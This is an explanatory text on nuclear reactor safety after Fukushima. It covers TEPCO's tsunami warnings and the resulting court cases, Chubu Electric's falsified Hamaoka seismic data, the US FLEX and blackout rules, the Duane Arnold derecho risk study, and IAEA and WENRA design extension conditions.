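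The 2002 method kept the same assumption. Its standard model included no tsunami-producing earthquake along the trench off Fukushima, so every tsunami height that TEPCO calculated with it left out the most important source. The Diet commission criticized the power companies' involvement in drawing up the method.

### The warnings of 2002 and 2008

In July 2002 a Japanese government body, the Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion, published a different assessment. It counted three large tsunami-producing earthquakes along the Japan Trench in about 400 years, or one every 133 years, and concluded that another could occur anywhere along the trench. This rate implied a 20% chance of one somewhere along the trench in the next 30 years. Each earthquake would break about a quarter of the trench, so any particular stretch, including the one off Fukushima, would have one about every 530 years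 on average.

TEPCO applied this assessment to its plant in 2008. It modeled a magnitude 8.3 earthquake off Fukushima, based on the source of a destructive 1896 tsunami that had struck farther north. The highest calculated water level was 15.7 meters, which would flood the main buildings.

The company had reasons to doubt the result. The headquarters rated its confidence in this part of the assessment as fairly low, and the civil engineers' method gave a much smaller wave. In July 2008 Sakae Muto, a senior TEPCO executive, decided to ask the civil engineers' society to study the matter. The study was still in progress in March 2011. TEPCO reported the 15.7-meter figure to the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), the regulator at the time, on March 7, four days before the earthquake.

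Asking for more research was defensible, but taking no precautions in the meantime was much harder to justify. If TEPCO had given the 2002 assessment only a 50% chance of being right, the estimated frequency would have fallen from once in 530 years to about once in 1,000, or a 4% chance in 40 years. Not every such earthquake would have produced the highest wave, so the frequency of that wave might have been several times lower. But because of the cliff edge, a large share of those waves would have led to a core melt. By comparison, WASH-1400 had estimated the frequency of core melts from all causes at one in 20,000 reactor-years. The IAEA records that TEPCO took no interim measures in response to the higher estimates and that NISA did not require it to act promptly.

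Other warnings concerned flooding. A storm flooded two reactors at Le Blayais in France in 1999, and the Indian Ocean tsunami of 2004 flooded seawater pumps at a plant near Madras in India. In 2006, according to the Diet commission, NISA and TEPCO learned that a tsunami reaching ground level at Fukushima Daiichi could cause a complete loss of power. Geologists had meanwhile found sand far inland from a tsunami in the year 869, and one of them raised it with NISA's experts in 2009. Japan did not require owners to reassess their hazards periodically, so no one had a deadline for responding to these findings.

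### Why nobody had prepared for a long blackout

Japan's 1990 safety design guide required a plant to shut down safely and stay cool after a short loss of all AC power. An official commentary added that designers need not consider a prolonged loss, because they could expect the power lines or emergency generators to be repaired. In practice, regulators took "short" to mean about 30 minutes. The Fukushima plant's batteries could last about eight hours, well beyond the requirement.

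The guideline treated the outside lines and the emergency generators as independent supplies, so if both failed, one would probably return. This was reasonable for a lightning strike combined with a faulty diesel generator, but not for an earthquake that cuts the lines and a tsunami that floods the generators, blocks the roads and ties up the emergency services. Japanese regulators reviewed the question in the early 1990s, after the United States had issued its blackout rule. The Diet commission found that the regulators had told the power companies that a longer blackout need not be considered, and had asked the companies to supply the reasons.

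Preparation for severe accidents was weak in other ways. TEPCO had written guidelines, but they did not cover a loss of power at several reactors at once, and crews had not practiced for that. TEPCO's probabilistic studies left out flooding inside the plant and were optimistic about what operators could do. The IAEA also faults the regulator for requiring little preparation for severe accidents.

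Of the three failures, this one had the least to do with seismology. Plant operators can keep spare batteries on a hill, put watertight doors on a switchgear room and train a crew to open a relief valve without station power, even if they cannot predict the height of the next tsunami. These measures would have helped after a flood from almost any cause. The Diet commission suggested that the accident might have been preventable if NISA had passed on to plant operators the measures that the United States ordered after September 2001, which did not depend on the cause of the damage. In 2012 the NRC went further and ordered US plants to prepare for extended blackouts.

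### Onagawa and Tokai

Four other nuclear plants stood on the same coast, and all their reactors reached safe shutdown. Two are especially useful for comparison.

Onagawa, north of Fukushima, was the closest nuclear plant to the earthquake. Its owner, Tohoku Electric, began in the late 1960s with a tsunami estimate of about 3 meters, much like TEPCO's. But it built the plant at an elevation of 14.8 meters, after an internal debate in which Yanosuke Hirai, a former vice president, argued for high ground. The 2011 tsunami reached about 13 meters and the earthquake lowered the land by about a meter, so the site stayed less than a meter above the water. One of its five outside power lines also kept working. Some water entered a basement through an instrument opening and disabled part of one unit's emergency power.

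Tokai Daini, south of Fukushima, had a narrower escape. In 2007 the local prefecture published a higher tsunami estimate, and by September 2010 the plant's owner, Japan Atomic Power, had raised the wall around its seawater pumps from 4.9 to 6.1 meters. The 2011 tsunami reached about 5.4 meters, high enough to have flooded all the pumps behind the old wall. Water got in through a section that workers had not finished sealing and disabled one of three emergency generators. The other two kept the reactor cool until outside power returned two days later.

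Tokai is a stronger comparison for TEPCO than Onagawa. Tokai's owner received a new tsunami estimate in the same years as TEPCO, regarded it as uncertain, and started building defenses anyway. Had it waited for scientists to agree, it would probably have lost all three generators. Onagawa's example does not prove that TEPCO should have known better, because Onagawa lies on a deeply indented coast where bays amplify tsunamis, and people there remembered the disasters of 1896 and 1933, while TEPCO's designers had no such local history.

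### Unforeseeable or ignored

TEPCO at first described the tsunami as beyond anything it could have assumed. The Diet commission concluded that the accident "could and should have been foreseen and prevented", and blamed regulators who had come to serve the companies they supervised. The IAEA was less accusatory. It described a widespread assumption in Japan that nuclear plants were safe, which discouraged people from questioning how safe they were.

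Much of the disagreement is about whether someone had to foresee the earthquake itself or only the height of the flood. Hardly anyone predicted an earthquake of magnitude 9.0 off Fukushima, but the plant's survival depended on the height of the water. TEPCO had already calculated that a much smaller earthquake could cause a flood of about 15 meters, which was close to the actual height.

Japanese courts have disagreed about whether this made anyone legally responsible. In June 2022 the Supreme Court ruled by three to one that the state did not have to compensate evacuees, without deciding whether the tsunami was foreseeable. The majority reasoned that if the government had ordered protection based on the 2008 calculation, TEPCO would probably have built seawalls designed for the calculated wave, which came mainly from the southeast. The real wave was much larger and came over the eastern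 side as well, so the majority concluded that the walls would not have prevented the accident. Justice Mamoru Miura dissented, arguing that the government could also have required TEPCO to make the buildings watertight.

A month later, however, in a suit by TEPCO shareholders, the Tokyo District Court found the 2002 assessment reliable enough to require action and held that watertight buildings would probably have prevented the disaster. It ordered four former executives to pay the company about 13 trillion yen, or roughly $95 billion. In March 2025 the Supreme Court upheld the acquittal of two of them, including Muto, on criminal negligence charges. In June 2025 the Tokyo High Court overturned the shareholder judgment, finding that the assessment had not given the executives enough reason to foresee such a tsunami.

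The later court rulings do not show that TEPCO's engineering response to the warning was good. In the criminal case, the courts asked whether the executives had a duty to shut the plant down before March 2011. Because a shutdown is very expensive, the judges understandably wanted firm evidence before finding such a duty. Watertight doors and portable generators cost far less, so weaker evidence would have justified them. The Supreme Court's 2022 reasoning depends on the assumption that TEPCO would have relied on walls alone. Evidence in the trials weakened that assumption by showing that Japan Atomic Power had used the 2002 assessment at Tokai and begun making buildings there watertight. Saying that TEPCO ignored the estimate is too strong, because the company sent it for review, but it is wrong to call the tsunami unforeseeable.

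### Hamaoka and the choice of seismic data

The 15.7-meter figure for Fukushima was calculated honestly, though managers then set it aside. Chubu Electric Power, which owns the Hamaoka plant on the coast about 200 kilometers west of Tokyo, tampered with its own hazard calculation. Seismologists expect a very large earthquake in the region, and the plant's reactors have been shut since 2011 at the government's request. Chubu built a seawall 22 meters high and applied to the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA) in 2014 to restart Unit 4 and in 2015 to restart Unit 3. The NRA had replaced NISA in 2012 and issued stricter standards in 2013.

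Chubu had to establish the strongest shaking that the reactors must withstand. Engineers simulate an earthquake on a nearby fault many times because the result depends on details that nobody can know in advance. NEI Magazine's *Hamaoka safety review suspended* reports that Chubu told the NRA in 2019 that it ran 20 simulations under different conditions and used them to find a representative or average motion. But before 2018 it had produced several sets of 20 and submitted one of its choice. Later it chose one simulation, then picked 19 others that made it look like the average. NEI Magazine later reported that Chubu had asked a contractor to select favorable data from more than 1,000 simulated waves, and in some cases from nearly 30,000.

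A calculation with invented numbers shows how far the second trick could lower the average. Suppose that 1,000 simulated waves have an average peak of 1,000 gal and a standard deviation of 300. A randomly chosen set of 20 would average between about 870 and 1,130 gal 95% of the time. Someone who made 50 such sets and submitted the lowest could bring the average down to about 850. Someone who started with a wave of 600 gal could go much lower. About 90 of the 1,000 waves would be weaker still, so it would be easy to choose 19 others, some weaker and some stronger, that brought the set's average to about 600. A reviewer who received only those 20 waves could repeat the averaging and find it correct.

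In 2023 the NRA broadly accepted Chubu's figure for the maximum shaking. An outside tip in February 2025 led the agency to demand an explanation, and Chubu made the matter public on January 5, 2026. The NRA suspended its review two days later. Its investigators found that Chubu had rewritten data in 69 of the 225 sets under examination after the inquiry began.

A committee of outside lawyers confirmed the manipulation in September. At least 208 of the 225 assessments involved improper practices such as concealment and false explanations, according to Xinhua's *Investigation confirms data fraud by Japanese nuclear plant operator* (2026). World Nuclear News' *Chubu withdraws restart applications for Hamaoka units* (2026) reports that the falsification had begun by about 2012 and that senior managers dismissed employees' warnings in 2019 and 2021. The committee did not link the president or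 the chairman directly to the manipulation. But top management had made an early restart a key target and harshly reprimanded the permit team over delays, according to ABC News' *Japanese utility execs resign over falsified quake safety data* (2026). The president and the chairman resigned, and Chubu decided to withdraw its restart applications. In November it announced penalties for seven former executives, according to *Chubu Electric Submits Improvement Plan over Hamaoka Scandal* (2026).

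No reactor at Hamaoka operated on the basis of the false figures, so they did not expose the public to added risk. The case is still troubling because it undermines the main advantage of fixed design values, which is that outsiders can check them. The NRA could compare the plant's strength with the specified shaking, but the licensee had influenced that specification by choosing which simulations the regulator saw. To check the specification, a reviewer would have needed either the full set of simulations or a selection rule set before anyone ran them.

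The regulator could run its own simulations as another check. A legislator, Kotaro Tatsumi, asked the NRA on November 24 to do this to guard against a repetition. The NRA declined, according to *規制委が独自解析を* (2026) in Shimbun Akahata, the Japanese Communist Party's newspaper. Chubu has said it will apply again after reforming its organization.

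## Portable equipment and procedures required in the United States

On March 23, 2011, twelve days after the earthquake, NRC chairman Gregory Jaczko told the agency's staff to review whether US rules needed to change. Six senior staff members reported in July. *The Near-Term Task Force Review of Insights from the Fukushima Dai-ichi Accident* (Miller, Cubbage and colleagues, 2011) judged a similar accident unlikely in the United States and found no imminent risk in letting plants run. But it considered the NRC's approach incomplete "without a strong program for dealing with the unexpected" and made 12 recommendations.

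### A patchwork of rules

The task force looked at what US rules would have required at each stage of an accident like Fukushima. The requirements became weaker as the accident became worse. Plants had to meet strict standards for protection against earthquakes and floods, which was part of the design basis. They also had to be able to cope with a blackout, but to looser standards. Guidelines for handling a melting core were voluntary. NRC inspectors paid most attention to design-basis events and little to voluntary measures, because they had no requirement to inspect those measures against.

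The task force of Miller and colleagues called the US rules a "patchwork" because regulators had written the design-basis rules in the 1960s and 1970s, then added others as accidents and new concerns arose. It also found the phrase "beyond design basis" vague and often misunderstood.

Its first recommendation was to gather the scattered requirements into one part of the regulations, called the "extended design basis", with its own quality standards and its own procedure for controlling changes. Probabilistic risk assessment would help sort events by frequency between the design basis and the extended design basis. The new structure would not by itself create or remove any requirement, but the NRC could use it to make voluntary measures compulsory or to move some existing design-basis requirements into the less strict extended category.

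The task force argued that Fukushima justified raising the level of protection regarded as adequate, as the NRC had done after the September 2001 attacks. The agency could then impose new requirements without the backfit rule's usual cost test.

The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, urged the commissioners to separate the framework from the other recommendations, Breaking Energy reported. Task force members objected that the other 11 followed from it. The commissioners separated it, and the staff returned to it in December 2013. Satorius, in *NRC Staff Recommendation for the Disposition of Recommendation 1*, sought approval for a reduced version with a "design-basis extension" category, meant to make future requirements consistent. One commissioner found "merit" in the idea, according to a published vote in the NRC's records, but the Commission declined to adopt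 the category in 2014. Two years later it decided to keep the existing framework. By then the NRC had required much of the equipment that the task force wanted, but without the proposed framework that was supposed to unify the requirements.

### The orders of 2012 and 2013

On March 12, 2012, the NRC issued three orders. The most important required the owners of every US power reactor to be able to cool the core and the used fuel, and protect the containment, indefinitely without the plant's permanently installed sources of alternating current. Owners had to be able to do this at all the reactors on a site at once. Under the 1988 blackout rule, most plants had needed to last only four or eight hours.

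A second order required reliable water-level instruments in the pools that hold used fuel. At Fukushima, officials feared for days that the pool at Unit 4 had boiled dry, but the fuel was still under water. The new instruments had to distinguish three levels: enough water for the normal cooling system, enough to shield someone standing beside the pool from radiation, and barely enough to cover the fuel. The third order dealt with containment vents at certain boiling water reactors, and the NRC replaced it with a stricter one in June 2013.

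The agency also sent letters asking owners to inspect their flood and earthquake protection and to recalculate both hazards with current data and methods. Miller and colleagues had found that design-basis floods differed from plant to plant, and sometimes between reactors on the same site, depending on when each received its license. Some plants relied too heavily on sandbags and temporary walls. The letters required owners to supply information but did not specify what they would have to do if the new figures were higher.

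### How FLEX works

In August 2012 the Nuclear Energy Institute submitted a guide to meeting the first order. The strategy's full name is "diverse and flexible coping strategies", which the industry shortens to FLEX. Planners begin by assuming that every reactor on the site has lost alternating-current power and its normal access to the ultimate heat sink. The river or sea is still there, but the pumps that normally bring in its water have stopped. Planners do not have to say what caused this. The response has three phases:

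1. **Installed equipment.** Steam from the reactor drives a pump that supplies cooling water, and batteries power the instruments and valves. Operators switch off less important equipment to make the batteries last longer.
2. **Portable equipment on site.** Workers bring pumps and generators out of storage and attach them to connections that the owner has installed in advance. The generators recharge the batteries, and the pumps take over when the steam-driven pump can no longer run.
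3. **Equipment from elsewhere.** Two national centers, in Memphis and Phoenix, keep larger pumps and generators ready to deliver within about 24 hours. According to the NRC, these outside resources must be sufficient to keep the plant cool indefinitely.

The order of the phases suits the decline in decay heat. According to the Way-Wigner formula, a core that produced 3,000 megawatts of heat for a year still gives off about 19 megawatts eight hours after shutdown, enough to boil away 30 tonnes of water an hour. An ordinary fire engine can pump several times that. Installed equipment has to cover the early hours, when the core needs more water and the crew is still laying hoses.

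A portable pump works only at low pressure, so operators must first release steam from the reactor through working valves. The crews at Fukushima had fire engines but could not lower the pressure in time at Units 2 and 3. FLEX plans therefore include maintaining direct current for the relief valves as well as finding another source of water.

### What FLEX still takes for granted

A FLEX planner, unlike the designer of a flood wall, can prepare for lost power without predicting whether a flood, a storm or a grid fault will cause it. The same generator would help in all three cases, and after an event nobody had imagined. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Going Beyond the ‘Design-Basis Event’* criticizes design-basis planning because it "does not encourage planning for the unexpected". FLEX partly addresses that criticism, but it depends on several assumptions of its own.

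The standard FLEX scenario assumes that the steam-driven pump and the batteries survive. At Fukushima, Units 1, 2 and 4 lost battery power within 15 minutes of the flood. A US plant in that condition would be worse off than the scenario assumes, and its crew would need other procedures, such as those written after 2001 for large fires and explosions, which include running a steam-driven pump by hand.

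FLEX also requires enough people on site. The industry's guide assumes that nobody can reach the site for the first six hours and that access remains difficult until about 24 hours after the event. The staff already there, possibly a night shift, must look after all the reactors and move the equipment, perhaps over debris.

Operators also have to decide early, with incomplete information, whether to assume that power will not return soon. If they wait, the batteries may drain before the portable generators are running. If they act at once, they switch off circuits that they might need to restart a failed diesel generator, and the crew has to stop repairing the diesels to set up FLEX.

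Finally, the portable equipment must survive the event. The guide tells owners to consider earthquakes, floods, high winds, snow and extreme heat when they choose where to store it and how to move it. Someone must therefore still choose a flood height to plan for, both at the storage building and along the route from it. If a flood reaches both the emergency diesels and the portable generators, FLEX does little to prevent a meltdown. The NRC's commissioners later disagreed over which flood height owners had to use.

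### Vents without filters

The June 2013 order covered boiling water reactors with Mark I and Mark II containments. These containments are small for the amount of heat the reactor produces, so steam and hydrogen can raise the pressure quickly in an accident. Operators may have to vent some of the gas to keep the containment from failing. Operators at Fukushima struggled to open the vent valves without electricity or compressed air. The order requires vents that work during a blackout and withstand the heat, radiation and hydrogen of a severe accident.

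In November 2012 the NRC staff had recommended going further and requiring filters, which trap most of the radioactive particles before the gas leaves the plant. They estimated that filters would cost about $15 million per reactor and calculated that the measurable benefits did not justify the cost. They recommended filters anyway because they thought the calculations gave too little weight to defense in depth and to uncertainty about how a severe accident would develop.

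As in other backfit decisions, the estimated frequency of meltdowns could decide the result. In an invented example, a $15 million filter would prevent $6 billion of harm in each meltdown, at a reactor with 25 years left to run. The expected benefit would be half the cost if meltdowns happened once in 20,000 reactor-years, but twice the cost if they happened once in 5,000.

Opponents also pointed out that in these reactors, gas from the core can pass through a large pool of water before it reaches the vent, and the pool already traps much of the radioactive material. Adding water to the containment would also cool molten fuel and help stop it from breaching the building. A filter on the vent cannot prevent a breach or catch material that escapes through one. Supporters replied that a filter would still reduce the release if the pool or the water supply performed worse than expected.

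In March 2013 the commissioners ordered the stronger vents but asked the staff to study the filters further. Owners could meet the later part of the order with a plan for adding and managing water. The staff estimated that the risk to individuals near a plant was well below the NRC's safety goals, and in August 2015 the commissioners ended work on a filter rule. Adding water is probably the better first measure because it addresses the cause of a breach. But it requires pumps and people during a severe accident, whereas some filters can work for many hours without either.

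### The rule of 2019

An order binds only the licensees who receive it, so the NRC also wrote a general rule that would cover future applicants. The rule, Section 50.155, took effect on September 9, 2019, more than eight years after the task force reported. It made the mitigation strategies and fuel pool instruments permanent requirements and incorporated the fire and explosion measures. Plants had already done most of the work, and NRC (2019) estimated the extra cost at only about $110,000 per site, or $7.2 million in total.

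The staff's draft would have required owners to protect FLEX equipment against the newly calculated floods and earthquakes wherever these were worse than the design basis. In January 2019 the commissioners voted three to two to remove this requirement. The final rule requires only "reasonable" protection from natural events as severe as those in the plant's original design basis. It also requires training, but not the periodic drills that the NRC proposed in 2015. The task force had wanted to make the severe accident guidelines compulsory, but the commissioners left them voluntary at the 2015 proposal stage.

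The majority, Kristine Svinicki, Annie Caputo and David Wright, reasoned that the 2012 order had established the requirements for adequate protection, and that these requirements did not include the newer hazard figures. Extending the requirement to every plant would need its own justification under the backfit rule. The NRC was already reviewing the new figures site by site and could order changes at a particular plant if the review supported them.

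Jeff Baran and Stephen Burns dissented. Baran objected that the NRC would let plants prepare for hazards calculated decades earlier, even though it now had better estimates of the hazards at their sites. The decision also departed from the Commission's direction in 2015, when it agreed that owners needed to address the new flood figures in their mitigation strategies. In April 2019 Bloomberg reported, based on correspondence between the NRC and owners, that 54 US plants faced flood risks their designers had not allowed for.

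The majority had a reasonable point that a uniform rule could require expensive work for little gain. A recalculated flood may exceed the old one by a few centimeters, or reach a door that workers can easily seal. Most plant owners had assessed their FLEX plans against the new figures at the NRC's request, and some had changed their plans. The dispute was therefore partly over whether these improvements would be enforceable.

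On the purpose of FLEX, however, the dissenters had the stronger argument. Owners bought the equipment for events that exceed the design basis, but protecting it only against the design-basis flood makes it least reliable in the larger floods, when a plant would need it most. A site-by-site review can correct this only where the NRC follows it with a requirement or the owner acts voluntarily. The task force had warned against relying on voluntary measures for a basic layer of defense.

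### What audits and tests have found

Every owner had to submit a plan, and the NRC audited the plans before inspecting the sites. NextEra, which owned the Duane Arnold plant in Iowa, filed its plan in February 2013 and reported its progress every six months, according to the NRC. Owners also timed crews as they completed urgent steps, such as connecting a generator. These exercises can reveal a hose that does not fit or a step that takes too long, but they are much less effective at reproducing the debris, darkness and confusion of a real disaster.

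Calculations suggest that FLEX can supply enough water if the equipment works. In NRC simulations of a loss of outside power, every case with FLEX injection ended successfully. Without FLEX, long-term cooling in the scenarios studied succeeded only if operators vented the containment early and could draw on a large storage tank.

Portable equipment is less reliable than permanently installed equipment. Preliminary industry data indicated that portable diesel generators were 3 to 10 times as likely to fail to start as installed emergency diesels, and that portable engine-driven pumps were at least 8 times as likely to do so as installed pumps. The difference is unsurprising because portable equipment spends most of its life in storage and does not have to meet the standards for safety-related equipment.

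### The storm at Duane Arnold

On August 10, 2020, a derecho, a long-lived windstorm that travels in a straight line, struck the Duane Arnold plant with gusts above 100 miles per hour. Hunter (2021) reconstructed the event for the NRC in *Loss of Offsite Power caused by High Winds during Derecho*. A grid disturbance at 12:35 p.m. automatically started both emergency diesel generators. Fourteen minutes later the plant lost outside power, and the reactor shut down. The storm had damaged all six supply lines. The diesels powered the safety equipment for about 25 hours, until workers restored the first line and reconnected it.

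Wind-blown debris entered the water that cooled Duane Arnold's diesel generators. About ten hours after the storm, debris clogged the strainer serving one diesel, and operators opened a bypass. The other diesel's strainer also began to clog. The diesels powered the pumps that supplied their cooling water, so losing either the diesels or the water system could have disabled the other. The plant had only two safety-related diesels and no neighboring reactor that could supply power.

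The plant never needed FLEX. NRC (2021) told other owners in an information notice that the storm slightly damaged the building that housed the portable equipment, but the equipment remained available. Staff discussed moving it into position after the storm passed but decided against it. The evidence from Duane Arnold is therefore a calculation of what could have happened if more equipment had failed.

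Hunter estimated an 8 in 10,000 chance that such an event would lead to core damage, given the storm and the equipment problems that occurred. Without FLEX, the chance would have been 78 in 10,000, almost ten times as high. If a similar event struck the plant once every 50 years, a frequency assumed here for illustration, it would damage the core about once in 62,500 reactor-years with FLEX and once in 6,400 without it.

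The largest contribution, about 35%, came from a sequence in which both diesels and both steam-driven pumps failed and power did not return within half an hour. FLEX does not help then, because the core would overheat before a crew could connect a portable pump. In another sequence, which contributed about 15%, the portable generators worked but the operators could not vent the containment. Failure of the portable generators contributed about 10%, and failure to recognize a long blackout in time contributed about 8%.

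Hunter also varied the assumptions one at a time:

| Assumption | Chance of core damage per 10,000 such events |
|---|---|
| Best estimate, with portable equipment 3 times as likely to fail as installed equipment | 8 |
| Portable equipment 10 times as likely to fail | 12 |
| Power must return within 72 hours even if FLEX works | 11 |
| Diesel with the bypassed strainer twice as likely to fail while running | 15 |
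| No credit for FLEX when the smaller of the two steam-driven pumps has failed | 17 |
| People 5 times as likely to make mistakes in using FLEX | 19 |
| No FLEX | 78 |

The result depended more on human performance than on the quality of the portable equipment. The estimates of human error were among the weakest in the analysis, because nobody had studied these tasks in detail and Hunter had to use provisional values. Even with five times as many errors, FLEX still reduced the risk by a factor of about four. The tenfold reduction is uncertain, but the calculation supports the conclusion that FLEX would have reduced the risk substantially.

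The event also showed the limits of the 1988 blackout rule. The first outside line came back after almost 23 hours. If both diesels had failed early, a plant prepared for a blackout of four or eight hours would have passed that limit before power returned, while FLEX was designed for longer outages. Duane Arnold had complied with the regulations, and the slides for NRC's *Public Meeting on Risk Insights Associated with DAEC Derecho* record no violations. Yet Hunter's estimate was more than 400 times the threshold at which the agency classes an event at that plant as a precursor to core damage.

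The NRC then examined eight other plants with different designs. The added risk from a similar storm varied from plant to plant, but was never high enough for the agency to consider immediate action. It advised owners that extra diesels with independent cooling, another source of cooling water and a way to bypass clogged strainers would reduce the risk. The notice imposed no new requirements.

### Section 50.155 in the 2026 proposals

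The NRC's licensing proposal of July 2026 does not list section 50.155 among its major changes. It would define "beyond design basis event" in the general regulations for the first time, and applicants could leave some events out of their analysis if those events were not credible. But it would not change the treatment of events that already have their own regulation, and it gives station blackout as an example. The same principle would probably apply to section 50.155. FLEX planning also starts from the loss of power, so an owner could not avoid it by showing that one particular cause was unlikely.

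A separate NRC proposal from June, *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026), would revise security and fitness-for-duty rules to reduce their burden. The fire and explosion measures now in section 50.155 were first required by a security order, so a change in security policy could affect them more easily than it would affect the blackout equipment.

The July proposal could affect FLEX indirectly. It would let owners use calculated changes in core damage frequency to show that some plant modifications do not need prior NRC approval, provided they maintain defense in depth and safety margins. If owners can count FLEX equipment in the calculation, a portable generator could make a reduction in permanent equipment appear less important. Estimates of how often portable equipment fails, and how often people fail to use it correctly, would then influence what owners may change without the NRC's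 prior approval.

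## Design extension conditions in international, European and Japanese rules

In 2012 the IAEA introduced "design extension conditions" into its standards, meaning accidents that go beyond the design-basis accidents but that designers must still address. After Fukushima, the NRC considered gathering its own requirements for events beyond the design basis into one category but decided against it. Under the IAEA's *SSR-2/1 (Rev. 1) Safety of Nuclear Power Plants*, the 2016 revision, designers choose a set of accidents that are more severe than the design-basis accidents or involve additional failures. They base the choice on engineering judgment, calculations for fixed scenarios and probabilistic assessments, then work out what practicable equipment would prevent these accidents or limit the harm.

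Many countries base their own rules on IAEA standards, although these do not bind governments. The Western European Nuclear Regulators' Association (WENRA) publishes "reference levels" that its members undertake to apply to existing reactors. WENRA revised these levels in 2014 to take account of the Fukushima accident. The later edition, WENRA (2021), has separate chapters on the design basis and design extension.

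### With and without a melted core

WENRA uses the term DEC A for the milder kind of design extension condition, in which the fuel is threatened but the plant can still prevent severe damage to it. The IAEA's 2024 guide *Design Extension Conditions and the Concept of Practical Elimination* gives station blackout and control rods failing to enter the core as common examples. Under the WENRA levels, the selection of these conditions starts with all events and combinations of events that could severely damage the fuel, except those judged with high confidence to be extremely unlikely. The selection must include common-cause failures and events that affect all the reactors on a site at once.

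In DEC B, the more severe kind, designers assume that prevention has failed and the core has melted, and must show that the containment would still work. They must make this assumption however low the calculated frequency of a meltdown, because under the IAEA guide a low frequency is not a reason to stop looking for ways to protect the containment. The NRC came close to the opposite position in 1985, when it abandoned a general rule on melted cores.

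The two kinds also differ from design-basis accidents in what counts as success and in how analysts may calculate it:

| | Design-basis accident | DEC without core melt | DEC with core melt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main aim | Control the accident with little or no harm | Prevent severe fuel damage | Keep radioactive material inside the containment |
| Protection needed outside the plant | None | At most, measures limited in time and area | At most, measures limited in time and area |
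| Calculation | Pessimistic | Realistic, with allowance for uncertainty | Realistic, with allowance for uncertainty |
| Equipment that counts | Equipment in a suitable safety class | Also equipment in a lower class, and mobile equipment if there is time to connect it | Also equipment in a lower class, and mobile equipment if there is time to connect it |

Countries apply the scheme differently. Some classify a very rare single event, such as an unusually large pipe break, as a design-basis accident, while others classify it as a design extension condition. Some do not subdivide design extension conditions. An IAEA survey of national practice found still "no common understanding" of the term. The IAEA's *Document Preparation Profile (DPP)* (2025) proposes a full revision of the 2016 standard, so the definitions may change.

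### Why the analysis may be more realistic

For a design-basis accident, WENRA's reference levels require analysts to assume pessimistic starting conditions, the worst single failure and a stuck control rod. Analysts may include the operation of equipment without a safety classification only if it makes the accident worse. The plant must normally manage without operator action for 30 minutes. The chapter on design extension has no single-failure rule, and analyses under it are not to be "unduly conservative".

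Whether a pump is adequate can depend on whether the analysis uses pessimistic or realistic assumptions. An hour after shutdown, a 3,000-megawatt core boils away about 15 kilograms of water a second, but the older US rules for loss-of-coolant accidents require analysts to assume 18. A pump that delivers 17 kilograms a second would fail the pessimistic test but could pass the realistic one, if the errors in the calculation were smaller than the 2-kilogram margin. One such pump might be enough for a design extension condition, whereas a design-basis accident would require a second in case the first failed.

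Realistic figures are also more useful to responders. If a pessimistic calculation shows that the fuel will overheat in two hours, but the crew really has four, they may abandon a repair that would have worked. But a realistic calculation leaves less room for mistakes. Both the IAEA and WENRA therefore require analysts to check for cliff-edge effects, in which a small change, such as a slightly hotter core or a slightly later connection, causes a meltdown.

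### Accidents that must be "practically eliminated"

Some accidents would release so much radioactive material, or release it so soon, that no practicable equipment or emergency plan could adequately protect the public. Designers must "practically eliminate" these accidents by showing that each one is either physically impossible or, with a high level of confidence, extremely unlikely.

The IAEA guide sorts the candidates into five groups. The first covers events that destroy the core and the containment at almost the same time, such as a burst reactor vessel. The second covers violent damage to the containment soon after a meltdown, for example from a hydrogen explosion, and the third covers slower damage, for example from molten fuel that penetrates the floor. The fourth covers accidents in which radioactive material bypasses the containment through a pipe or an open hatch. The fifth covers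 severe damage to used fuel in a storage pool, which may be outside the containment.

A meltdown at high pressure shows how the two kinds of proof differ. If the reactor vessel fails while the pressure inside is high, it can spray molten fuel into the containment and violently heat the air. In a pressurized heavy water reactor, the fuel sits in many separate pressure tubes, which would burst and release the pressure before much of the core could melt, so designers can argue that the accident is physically impossible. The accident is possible in an ordinary pressurized water reactor, so designers add valves that release the pressure before the vessel fails. They then have to show that the valves would work and that the operators would open them in time. The IAEA does not accept a claim of physical impossibility that depends on operators or active equipment.

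A low calculated frequency is not enough to show that an accident has been eliminated. Designers must also look for further practicable improvements and add up the frequencies of all the accidents they claim to have eliminated. Suppose a country allows one large release per million reactor-years, and a designer identifies 20 sequences that would each cause one release per 10 million reactor-years. Each sequence is well below the limit, but together they would cause one release per 500,000 reactor-years, twice the permitted frequency.

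The IAEA gives no numerical limit. In its survey, Finnish experts reported that their country requires the average estimated frequency of releases above 100 terabecquerels of cesium-137 to be below one in two million per year. That amount is roughly a hundredth of what Fukushima released into the air. No operating record could confirm such a low frequency, since 400 reactors at that limit would together average one such release every 5,000 years.

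"Practically eliminated" can therefore sound like a new name for "incredible", the word regulators used in the 1960s when they excluded a burst reactor vessel from the design basis. The IAEA still allows that exclusion, but now attaches detailed conditions. The owner must show that the steel is as free of defects as possible and can tolerate those that remain, that engineers understand how cracks grow, and that inspections will find them throughout the vessel's life. These conditions make the claim easier to challenge than a bare assertion of improbability, although "high confidence" remains a matter of judgment. The guide still requires emergency planning in case that judgment is wrong.

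### How to classify a prolonged blackout

A blackout that lasts for days could be classified as a design-basis accident, a design extension condition or part of the residual risk (the risk that remains after the plant has met its design requirements), and the classification determines what equipment the owner has to buy.

If the loss of outside power and all existing emergency generators is a design-basis accident, the plant must survive it using other equipment of the highest quality. The single-failure criterion then requires a spare, so the owner needs at least two more fully qualified power supplies, or another way of cooling the core that meets the same standard. This would be expensive and would still leave the question of what happens if the new supplies also fail.

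For station blackout as a design extension condition, the IAEA standard requires an alternate power source that is independent of the emergency generators and physically separate from them. Operators must be able to connect this source before the batteries run down, and the main instruments must keep working in the meantime. A single air-cooled diesel generator in its own building could meet these requirements.

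If a prolonged blackout is classed as a residual risk, the plant needs no permanent equipment specifically for it. The owner may keep a portable generator or rely on repairs. Before 2011, Japan's regulators in effect took this approach by requiring plants to cope with a blackout for only about 30 minutes.

The earlier example of a plant with two diesels in one basement shows why the second answer is usually the best. That plant had a blackout about once in 2,000 reactor-years, mainly because one storm could cut the power lines and flood both diesels. Two more diesels in the same basement would hardly change the figure, however high their quality, because the same flood could disable them too. One separate diesel on higher ground would reduce it to about once in 40,000 reactor-years, even if that diesel failed to start once in every 20 attempts.

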